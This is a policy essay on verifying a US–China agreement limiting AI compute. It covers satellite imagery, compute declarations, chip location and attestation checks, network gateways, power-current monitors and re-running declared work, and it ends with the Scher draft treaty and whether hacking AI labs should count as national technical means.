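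Images also cannot show what the chips are doing or, in many cases, who is using them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many systems are available remotely through cloud services, so a company could train a model in a country where it owns no chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without measures such as requiring companies that rent out chips to identify their customers.

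Small sites are harder to find. Epoch AI thinks data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share of AI compute, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large ones may look too ordinary for analysts to find without a lead. Searching a country full of warehouses and factories is much harder than finding an undisclosed missile complex on empty steppe, as CORONA could in the early 1960s.

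The largest sites are the hardest to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that their massive chillers are difficult to conceal. Satellites are therefore most useful against a cheat who concentrates chips in one place, though an agreement that limited large sites would give cheats a reason to spread them out. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements to six stronger verification methods, one of which is national intelligence work, which they take to include hacking.

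### How long a large run takes

Proposals usually measure a training run by its number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard threshold above which governments would look more closely at a model.

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit format often used for training, so 100,000 H100s can perform at most 9.89 × 10^19. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so suppose they achieve 40% of the maximum, or about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

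That was the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 now has more than eleven times its capacity and could do the same work in two and a half days. Both times may be overestimates, because Epoch AI believes that most frontier developers now train in an 8-bit format, in which an H100 is twice as fast. In that format, the times would fall to about 15 days and 30 hours.

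The comparison with silos fails for short training runs. Satellites could detect a silo, or Colossus 2, during its long construction, but they would have little chance of detecting a run that lasted only days, even if training looked different from other work. A rule about runs would therefore require advance notice or a continuous record of what the chips did.

Scher and Thiergart describe one such record, which they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job, and the other side checks samples of it, for example by repeating part of a job on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

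How well this works depends on the limit. Suppose the 100,000 H100s run for a month and the operator can account for 95% of their work. The unexplained 5% is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, a cheat would need about 20 months to reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which would give the other side plenty of time to ask questions. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, the gap in one month is enough for five forbidden runs.

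*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers, which no satellite could find.

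At full use, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, so they would need about 7 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about 2 years to reach 10^24. (With 8-bit arithmetic, these times would also halve.) A group of chips that is legally exempt from monitoring could therefore pass the monitoring threshold in a week without anyone noticing. The 16-chip limit protects the higher threshold much better, since few cheats would want to wait two years for a model.

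A cheat might avoid the wait by linking many small groups of chips. A hundred groups of 16 chips, working together perfectly, would reach 10^24 operations in a week. In practice they would take longer because chips in different places exchange data slowly, but researchers are getting better at training across distant sites. Scher and Thiergart worry that separate clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres.

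The threshold largely determines what governments must declare. With a limit of 10^26, a list of large data centres and notices of large runs would cover most of what matters, and satellites could check much of it. With a limit of 10^24, governments would have to account for almost every AI chip. The world had 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, enough for more than 900,000 groups of 16, whereas the 1972 freeze covered about 4,000 missile launchers on land and at sea.

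### Reports to one's own government

The United States briefly required something like a compute declaration. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations. Companies also had to report the location and total power of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips falls just short of that threshold at 16-bit precision but reaches almost twice the threshold at 8-bit precision. Any agreement between rivals would have to specify which precision to use when measuring computing power.

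Belfield, writing while the order was in force, saw such reporting duties as a first step towards audits of data centres and, eventually, an international agency modelled on the IAEA. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal law with the same duties has replaced it.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will. These duties began in August 2025 and apply to American and Chinese companies that offer such models in the EU. Developers must also document the computation and energy used in training. But the law does not require a list of data centres or chips, and it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

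California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires them to report serious safety incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish their safety procedures. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims. Neither law gives the state an inventory of chips. According to Belfield, a draft Chinese AI law also used a compute threshold.

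Even the 2023 American order would have done little to reassure Beijing. The reports went to the Commerce Department, and Chinese officials had no way to check them. Those officials would also worry at least as much about the US government as about American companies, and the government could exempt a secret AI project of its own. Soviet missile factories presumably reported their output to Moscow, but this did not reassure Washington until the INF Treaty required Moscow to hand over its own list and let Americans check it.

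MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report argues that domestic laws can rely on weaker checks than treaties can, because companies have more to lose from defying their own government. It adds that some verification tools would be more than domestic regulators need. Domestic reports could still be useful to a treaty, because a government cannot declare data centres it doesn't know about. The American government would need something like the 2023 order before it could give China an accurate list of American data centres.

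### What a chip count says about a model

Even a perfect declaration would measure only computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, so any fixed threshold becomes less strict over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times their proposed limit. If the trend continued, a developer could match R1's performance about sixteen months later with 10^24 FLOP, just within the limit.

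A newer and better model can also take less computation to train than an older one from the same company. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP and its more capable successor, GPT-5, at about 6 × 10^25. If those estimates are right, a rule that required notice of runs above 10^26 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, while the European threshold would have covered both.

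One reply to this objection, from Belfield, is that developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, but they know roughly how much computation a run will take before it begins. This makes compute useful as a trigger for closer examination even if it is a poor measure of danger. Governments could also change the threshold as methods improve, provided they agreed in advance to do so.

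Another reply is that a developer with better algorithms usually gains more from having more chips. A total count of a rival's chips therefore gives a rough upper limit on what it can do with a given set of methods. The count also covers experiments and the running of finished models, which a list of big training runs would miss. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments may need to monitor these activities too, since developers can improve a model considerably after the main training run.

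The ceiling is only as good as the rival's knowledge of those methods. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their draft would restrict research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs. Counting chips would not reveal such research, so verifiers would use interviews, whistleblowers and other methods to detect it. They would again be looking for what researchers know and what is on their computers, the same information a hacker would seek.

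## 2023 to 2026: monitoring built into AI chips or attached to them

Satellite images and compute declarations cannot prove what the chips in a data centre are computing. The most direct way to find out is to take readings at the chips. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, so that inspectors could examine a few chips and check the fingerprints against the owner's report. Researchers have since worked out several ways to get such readings without the owner handing over the model, using either functions built into the chip or a separate device on a network cable or power line.

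### Timing a chip's answer

A chip's location is probably the easiest thing to check. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key its maker stored inside it and sends the result back. The server verifies the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered, and measures how long the answer took. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to estimate the chip's position from the response times measured by several servers.

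No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from the server to the chip and back, it has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip is probably closer, since light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed and cables rarely run straight.

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, gets an answer from the chip 6 milliseconds after sending a query. The chip must be within 900 kilometres of Singapore. It cannot be in Guangzhou, some 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow answer does not prove that the chip is far away, since a congested network also causes delays.

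*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a small trial on a cloud machine. The measured delays were consistent with the machine's true location and ruled out 9 of 11 false locations around the world, but not the other two. One of the 169 measuring points that responded gave a physically impossible result because its own location was recorded incorrectly, and the method discarded that result.

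The technique is close to practical use. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Engineers have tried a basic version on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on the newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald think regulators could introduce such checks in about a year, whereas Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that it would take two to four years.

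The check works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it misses chips in transit, when smugglers usually divert them. A determined owner might also distort the timing or compromise one of the servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central register of chips and many servers near high-risk countries, which would make this harder.

For a treaty, the check could confirm that the chips on a declared list are near their listed locations. It would also catch non-working replicas that a visitor might mistake for real servers, because a replica has no secret key and cannot sign anything. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald summarise, the scheme used such replicas, with serial-number stickers, to fool inspectors. But the check would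 not detect a chip that the owner left off the list and never connected.

### Signed reports about a chip's work

The signature in a location check is a simple form of attestation, in which a device signs a report about its own state. When a chip starts up, it can compute a hash, a short string calculated from the software it is about to run. Any change to the software changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the software. The chip signs the hash together with a fresh random number from the checker, so that an old report can't be reused. The checker compares the hash with a list of approved hashes and learns only whether it matches.

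Cloud companies already sell this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft publishes a policy for one of its Azure services, listing the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions. A hospital can accept a signed report from such a service because it is willing to trust Microsoft and the chipmakers, but a rival government has to consider that the chipmaker holds the keys and could come under pressure from its own government.

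*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level is meant to detect active deception and combines attestation with short-notice inspections, continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample hardware. The researchers who devised the scale called its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

A chip could also sign a count of its operations. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s took 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, so each would report about 10^21 FLOP. The other government would add up the reports and learn the size of the run without seeing the data, the code or the weights.

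However, chips that answer customers' questions for a month can perform just as many operations as chips used for training, so the record would also have to include something that distinguishes the two. One candidate is the amount of data that chips exchange with each other, which is usually much larger in training.

Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, that total operation counts are too coarse for many rules governments might want. If an agreement allowed companies to use only models that had passed safety tests, a count of operations would not reveal the use of an untested one. A reliable count would be mostly sufficient, though, for checking compliance with a simple ceiling on the size of training runs.

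*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a more detailed record that still discloses little. A program running alongside the training software produces a public record of the run. An outsider who has the model's starting state can check this record with little computation and without trusting either program. The scheme assumes, however, that the trainer cannot forge or alter the hashing component. This assumption depends on good engineering and has no mathematical guarantee.

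### Devices attached from outside

Attestation requires the other side to trust the data a chip reports about itself. The other side can avoid this by supplying and attaching its own device, but the data centre's owner then has to worry that the device might be used to steal information.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for all the traffic between an AI data centre and the outside world. The device hashes everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the other government, while the owner keeps the traffic. Later the other government picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data in a secure facility for checking. The owner fails the check if it cannot.

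In this design, the other government's processor computes the hashes, and a glass splitter in the outgoing fibre gives the owner a copy of whatever the processor sends. The owner recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else has left. Where the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can use them to pass a message. The governments don't need a processor they both trust, because the parts they both rely on are optical and either can inspect them.

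The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre, but it does not stop the owner from running that work inside. It only works if the data centre has no other connection, so somebody has to guard the site.

Nobody has built the full device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, some 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits a second, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

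An electricity meter is simpler and discloses less, but a total alone is weak evidence. The energy cost of an operation varies, so the same electricity bill fits a range of workloads. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this range on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could do in its declared number format. (The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format.)

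That worst case combines every assumption that favours a cheater, but the researchers also found a realistic case in which at least 0.41 stayed hidden. With the strictest additional conditions, including the right to re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059. If that held for 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could be about three times the unexplained work in the earlier compute-accounting example. That would be manageable under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but not under one of 10^24.

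An observer can learn more from the pattern of the current over time than from the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He then fitted a detection program only to recordings of the chip in permitted states (idle, reading prompts or generating answers). The program flagged anything that looked different.

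Earlier studies took the opposite approach and taught programs to recognise training. Kimpson reports that these programs were 97% and 98% accurate, but that detection fell as low as 43% against some disguises they had not seen before.

Kimpson tried five ways of disguising training, and his program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

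The result is impressive for a clamp on a cable, but the experiment was narrow. The model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat this detector. The method also needs a complete and unaltered initial recording of permitted work. If the recording is incomplete, the monitor usually raises so many false alarms that the inspectors notice. If the operator has tampered with the recording, the monitor may miss training and give no sign of a fault. Inspectors can expose some of these failures by testing the monitor on work they know to be training.

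False alarms would also be a problem at scale. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day, though this rate comes from a single alarm and could easily be several times higher or lower. Inspectors would presumably react only when thousands of chips raised alarms together, as should happen in a large training run.

### Running some of the work again

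Several of these schemes, like compute accounting, end with someone repeating a sample of the declared work to see whether the answers match. If a fraction p of the owner's records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, they miss every false one with probability (1 − p)^k. If one record in a thousand is false, inspectors who check 3,200 records have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues point out that this probability does not depend on the total number of records.

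The sample has to grow as the cheating gets rarer. If only one record in 100,000 is false, 3,200 checks have about a 3% chance of finding a false one. Repeating those checks every day for a month raises the chance to about 62% if the cheating continues. A lower chance of detection might be enough to deter a government that would suffer badly from exposure.

Checking a computation by repeating it works only if the result is the same each time, and on AI chips it often seems not to be. The chips round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, so results can differ slightly even when the owner is honest. A dishonest owner could dismiss a mismatch as rounding error, or hide information in the small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second through its answers, enough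 to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of these differences are avoidable. Results matched to the last bit when the chip type, software versions, number format and number of requests processed together were the same. The exceptions were some compressed models that used a particular piece of software. An owner would therefore have to log only a few settings, most of which seldom change.

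He also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced the exact results of four Nvidia chips, including the H100, so inspectors may not need the same hardware as the owner. His tests covered models answering prompts, and most covered only parts of a small model, though he did check one complete pass through it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme for checking training, aimed at customers who pay a company to adapt a model for them. The company saves hashes at the edges of each block of the computation, and the customer picks blocks to recompute inside a protected area of a processor.

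A customer may see the data in its own order, but a rival government can't see a frontier developer's data. In Cankaya's working draft for MIRI, the re-run therefore takes place inside the owner's site, on two separate computers, one trusted by each side. Nothing leaves the site unless the two computers' results match. If the re-run finds no problems, the other government might receive only the list of hashes that passed.

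### The six layers

Baker and colleagues grouped the main options into six layers, for agreements about thousands of chips that run for months. They think each layer could eventually verify an agreement on its own, so a violator would have to evade all six. The table combines their assessment with the experiments above.

| Layer | How ready it is | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Cloud companies sell simple versions. Nobody has one that would withstand a hostile state, and owners might have to replace existing chips. | Potentially the fullest record of what chips did, which the parties could restrict to hashes and agreed results |
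| Network taps | Detailed designs but no full device. Some versions would fit existing chips. | Hashes, plus a verdict on each sample |
| Power meters and other sensors | Laboratory tests on a few chips. Inspectors would also need trusted computers for re-runs. | How hard chips are working and, with a good sensor, what kind of work it is |
| Whistleblower programmes | Governments could start now, but success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. | Whatever the whistleblower chooses to reveal |
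| Interviews with staff | Governments could start now, but some staff may lie successfully. | The answers, which may include unrelated secrets |
| National intelligence | Already in use, with uncertain results | Whatever an agency can find, with no limit that the watched side has agreed |

The monitoring layers that governments could use soonest give the monitored state the least control over what information is disclosed. The technical layers could limit disclosure much more tightly, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. For the next few years, an agreement would probably have to rely mostly on people and intelligence agencies, using chip-based checks for simple facts such as location.

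### How far the comparison with missile telemetry goes

Telemetry from missile tests is the closest Cold War equivalent of a signed usage record, because the monitored country produced it for its own purposes and it also contained information needed to verify a treaty. Data centre operators also log what their chips do for their own reasons, and a total drawn from those logs could help verify a treaty. This might improve on telemetry, because the two sides would agree beforehand what to report and everything else would stay hidden.

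The comparison fails because the watched company or its supplier builds the counter that records a chip's operations. American analysts used American receivers and could compare the readings a missile broadcast with their own radar tracks, which could have exposed a false acceleration. The chip's count has no such outside check unless somebody adds one.

Kimpson's electrical current probe is closer to the Cold War arrangement, since in his design the inspecting side owns the probe, which measures a physical by-product of the work. But someone has to attach it to a cable inside the rival's data centre, so it is more like the scales and cameras that American inspectors used at the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant than like a satellite.

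Which government worries about the monitoring, and why, depends on who made the chip and where it is. Washington would doubt reports from a Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia, as Beijing would doubt reports from an Nvidia chip in Tennessee. When an Nvidia chip is in China, Beijing worries instead that it sends an American company too much information or lets that company control it.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

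On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking on exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware, and that such features would be a gift to hackers.

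The regulator published no technical evidence, and its summons may have been a bargaining move, since China wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. But the calls for tracking were real. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location features on advanced chips.

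Some researchers want chips to do much more than reveal their location. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip with many small security blocks that check for a valid licence, which is roughly what the Chinese regulator said it feared. The proposal is not evidence that Nvidia has built anything like it. Baker and colleagues urge caution about monitoring tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

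The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. Accounts differ on whether it requires location verification. Avellar and Grunewald quote a requirement for "mechanisms that implement location verification", and Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a congressional committee's press release, also describes location checks as mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the committee had chosen a lighter approach that accepted existing security practices and did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. The accounts may rest on different drafts. Either way, the Commerce Department would have a good deal of freedom in writing the rules.

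By November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

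Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test methods that an international agreement could later use. It can test the engineering, but it may do political harm, because Chinese officials will first encounter location checks as a tool for keeping chips out of China and will have reason to suspect them when they appear in a treaty.

An American law also would not cover chips that Americans did not design, such as the Huawei chips at Horinger, and the number of such chips will probably grow. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip its licences allowed it to ship there. A treaty would need either equivalent functions in Chinese chips, which Washington would distrust, or devices that work with any chip.

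### Devices that both sides can inspect

The two sides could design the monitoring device together and publish the design. Each side could then pull devices at random, take them apart and compare them with the drawings. Baker and colleagues list some of the missing pieces, including open, well-tested designs for the security features and a way to check a scanned chip against its published design. An Oxford laboratory working on such hardware expects to release its first design profile in late 2026, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *hardware ai governance lab*.

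However, publishing a chip's design does not show that the factory followed it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to detect tampering between a chip's design and its manufacture. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends using several at once. Even then, proving that a modern chip contains nothing hidden is extremely hard. Cankaya's working draft describes an alteration made during manufacture that researchers could hardly find with an electron microscope. It also says that nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple circuits.

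Cankaya therefore advises researchers to give up on a jointly trusted AI chip. Each side would trust only its own processors, and the two sides' processors would check each other's results, as in the gateway design. Both governments would need to inspect only simple parts such as the glass splitters, whose construction is visible under a microscope. This seems more promising because engineers could verify those parts, while nobody can establish that a whole AI chip is trustworthy. The approach would also work with both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, and neither country would have to wait for a new generation of hardware.

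The draft assumes guards or cameras at every monitored site, sensors for stray radio and sound signals, and random inspections of the equipment. Cankaya hopes the system will cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built it to test this.

Governments would also need to decide how to respond when a check fails, since a hash mismatch might result from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. Dismissing every mismatch as a fault would give cheats a ready excuse, while treating every one as a violation would soon end the agreement. Cankaya proposes that governments settle in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, until they can identify the cause. The last steps would be the hardest to agree on, because an owner who wants to prove that a failure was innocent may have to reveal the data that the hashes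 were meant to protect.

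## 2025 to 2026: draft treaty clauses for AI and the place of hacking

Two rivals that cannot agree on monitoring devices might fall back on spying and threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other build a superintelligence alone, and that each would sabotage the other's project first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

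Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation whose lowest rung is spying on a developer's workplace messages, its staff's devices and its buildings. They expect this to be easy, because at most companies a spy would need only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program. The next rung is covert sabotage, which includes stealing model weights and spoiling training runs. The two rungs may be hard to separate in practice, because a saboteur has to know what to target, and a hacker who has reached the staff's messages may already be most of the way to the training code.

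They don't want governments to depend on spying alone. The threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand inspections, which could show, for example, that a data centre only answers customers' questions and is not worth attacking. They compare these inspections with the Open Skies flights. In their scheme, agreed monitoring would supplement espionage and make mistakes less likely.

Arnold, in his AI Frontiers commentary, doubted that either government could see well enough for this to work, and gave four reasons. Watchers would concentrate on chips, compute and data centres, although better algorithms, model designs or use of data might matter as much. Progress might come too fast to detect, and a government that feared this would be tempted to attack before it was sure. AI development is also spread over many places, including at least a dozen American companies, some with several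 sites. Finally, the spying would alarm the other side and might turn into theft. Arnold added that a government could spread false information to make its developers look less advanced.

An agreement on monitoring would help with some of these problems. Declarations would reveal most of the large sites, however scattered, but nothing about algorithms. They would help with speed only if notice came before a training run. If superintelligence arrived within days or hours, the extreme case that worries Arnold, hardly any form of monitoring would be quick enough. A treaty could do most about the objection to spying, because it could give governments another way to learn some of what they now need spies to find out.

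### A draft for Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues have written the kind of clauses such a treaty would need. Their draft of November 2025 would ban large training runs, and its Article X repeats the 1972 promises about NTM, interference and concealment almost word for word.

Unlike the 1972 ABM Treaty, the draft defines NTM. Its Article II defines them as "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities" that parties use for verification. The draft also omits the treaty's exemption for existing construction practices, which had allowed shipyards that already had roofs to keep them.

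The word "cyber" could change what the whole clause permits, but the commentary does not explain it. The notes to Article X describe NTM as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing, without mentioning hacking. Since the definition ends with "other remote-sensing capabilities", "cyber" might cover only collection from outside, such as counting the servers that a company exposes to the internet. But it could also cover hacking into an AI laboratory to see whether a training run is over the limit.

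Article V would require each country to move every group of chips above the 16-chip limit into declared sites within 120 days. Each country would submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies could keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The owners of small groups might have to move their chips into a bigger data centre and use them remotely.

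The register would go to an international technical body, which Article X obliges to pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. The body would receive much more than chip counts. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the largest new runs that would be lawful, developers would have to show it their training code and data under supervision and hand over copies of the model on request. Under Article XIII, governments would not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but that article concerns the body's tests of models, and the draft doesn't specify which article prevails.

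A government that suspected an undeclared site could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the treaty's Executive Council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and in the meantime foreign officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

However, the council could approve an inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Governments might hesitate to use a veto because it would look suspicious, but a government whose request was vetoed would have a strong reason to turn to hacking instead.

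Under the draft, the United States and China would each run its own verification effort based on its existing intelligence services, because Scher and colleagues doubt that either would accept anything less. The draft also protects some human sources, which the 1972 agreements did not. Parties would have to offer asylum to anyone who reported a violation in good faith, and could not punish them. For example, Beijing would have to treat a Chinese engineer as a whistleblower if she told Washington about a hidden cluster of chips, but she would presumably lose that protection if she also brought the source code.

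Hacking comes up again in Article XII, which lets a party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These include cyber operations to sabotage the work and, as a last resort, military attacks. The other parties promise not to treat measured actions of this kind as provocations. The draft therefore allows hacking to stop a project, and perhaps also to monitor one.

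### An intruder in the laboratory

Suppose a security engineer at an AI company in California finds a hidden program on a server that stores records of training runs, and investigators trace it to Chinese intelligence. The consequences would depend on how the treaty treats hacking.

If hacking counts as NTM, Beijing can say that the program was checking compliance and that Washington has promised not to interfere with it. Normally the company would delete the program, fix the flaw that let it in and warn other companies. Each step would then disable a protected means of monitoring, so Washington would have to ask the company to leave the program alone or risk breaking the treaty. Chinese companies would be in the same position when they found American programs.

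Washington could still dispute the claim, because the clause protects only monitoring that is consistent with international law. Satellites meet that condition, unlike U-2 flights over Soviet territory, but lawyers have not settled whether hacking does. Chatham House, a British research institute, points out that a private company's activities fall outside a state's "inherently sovereign functions", which makes a break-in at one company hard to judge under the rules on sovereignty. Breaking into a computer is also a crime under American and Chinese law.

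The company could not tell what the program was for, either, and under Article XII Beijing might later have a treaty right to sabotage the company using access it had gained for monitoring. Protecting hackers would therefore probably make the cybersecurity dilemma worse, because the company would lose its usual remedy and nobody would know any more about the intruder's purpose.

The drafters could try to fix this by making the intruder register the program, sign it with a known key and read only certain files. But then the program would no longer be secret, and the company could more simply send the records or give the other side a read-only account. A right to hack would also favour countries with the best hackers. SIPRI's *Verification*, published by a Swedish peace research institute in the 1980s, observed that many states found it highly unsatisfactory for the few that could afford sophisticated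 NTM to verify treaties on their own. That objection would matter for a treaty like this one, which is meant to attract nearly every country.

The governments could instead exclude hacking. The clause would define NTM as instruments that collect information from outside a network, and would explicitly exclude from protection anyone who enters a computer without the owner's consent. The Californian company could then remove the program, publish its findings and help prosecutors, though American law would still forbid it to hack back. Beijing could deny involvement or say nothing, but it could not claim a right to be in the company's network. The 1972 agreements left agents and wiretaps in much the same position, neither protected nor banned.

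Excluding hackers would affect the dilemma in two ways. If the agreed monitoring worked, governments would have less need to break in for warning. But when a break-in was discovered, the victim would be less likely to believe an innocent explanation, since the intruder had a lawful way to check compliance. There would probably be fewer alarms, and each would be more serious. That seems a good trade if the declarations and devices work, but if they don't, hacking will continue as before.

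A complete ban on hacking AI laboratories would be hard to enforce. To verify compliance, a government would more or less have to hack the agency that employs the other side's hackers. A ban would also make it awkward to present evidence obtained by hacking, even though the draft allows a challenge inspection based on any "credible information".

A better addition would be a way for governments to ask each other questions. Arms Control Law's *Me Thinks They Doth Protest Too Much*, a blog post on cyber espionage, describes such an arrangement between the United States and Russia. Either side could make formal inquiries about a serious cyber incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the superpowers set up in 1987, and a direct line connected the White House and the Kremlin for crises. Under the Scher draft, a government that received a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge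 it and five days to explain. The explanation might be a lie, but Washington would at least have asked before deciding that the program in California was the start of an attack.

The last possibility is to leave NTM undefined, as in 1972. This would probably be the easiest text to negotiate. But leaving the term undefined worked in 1972 because each side had tolerated the other's satellites for a decade. There is no such understanding about AI laboratories. Governments expect each other to hack, but they also indict the hackers they identify.

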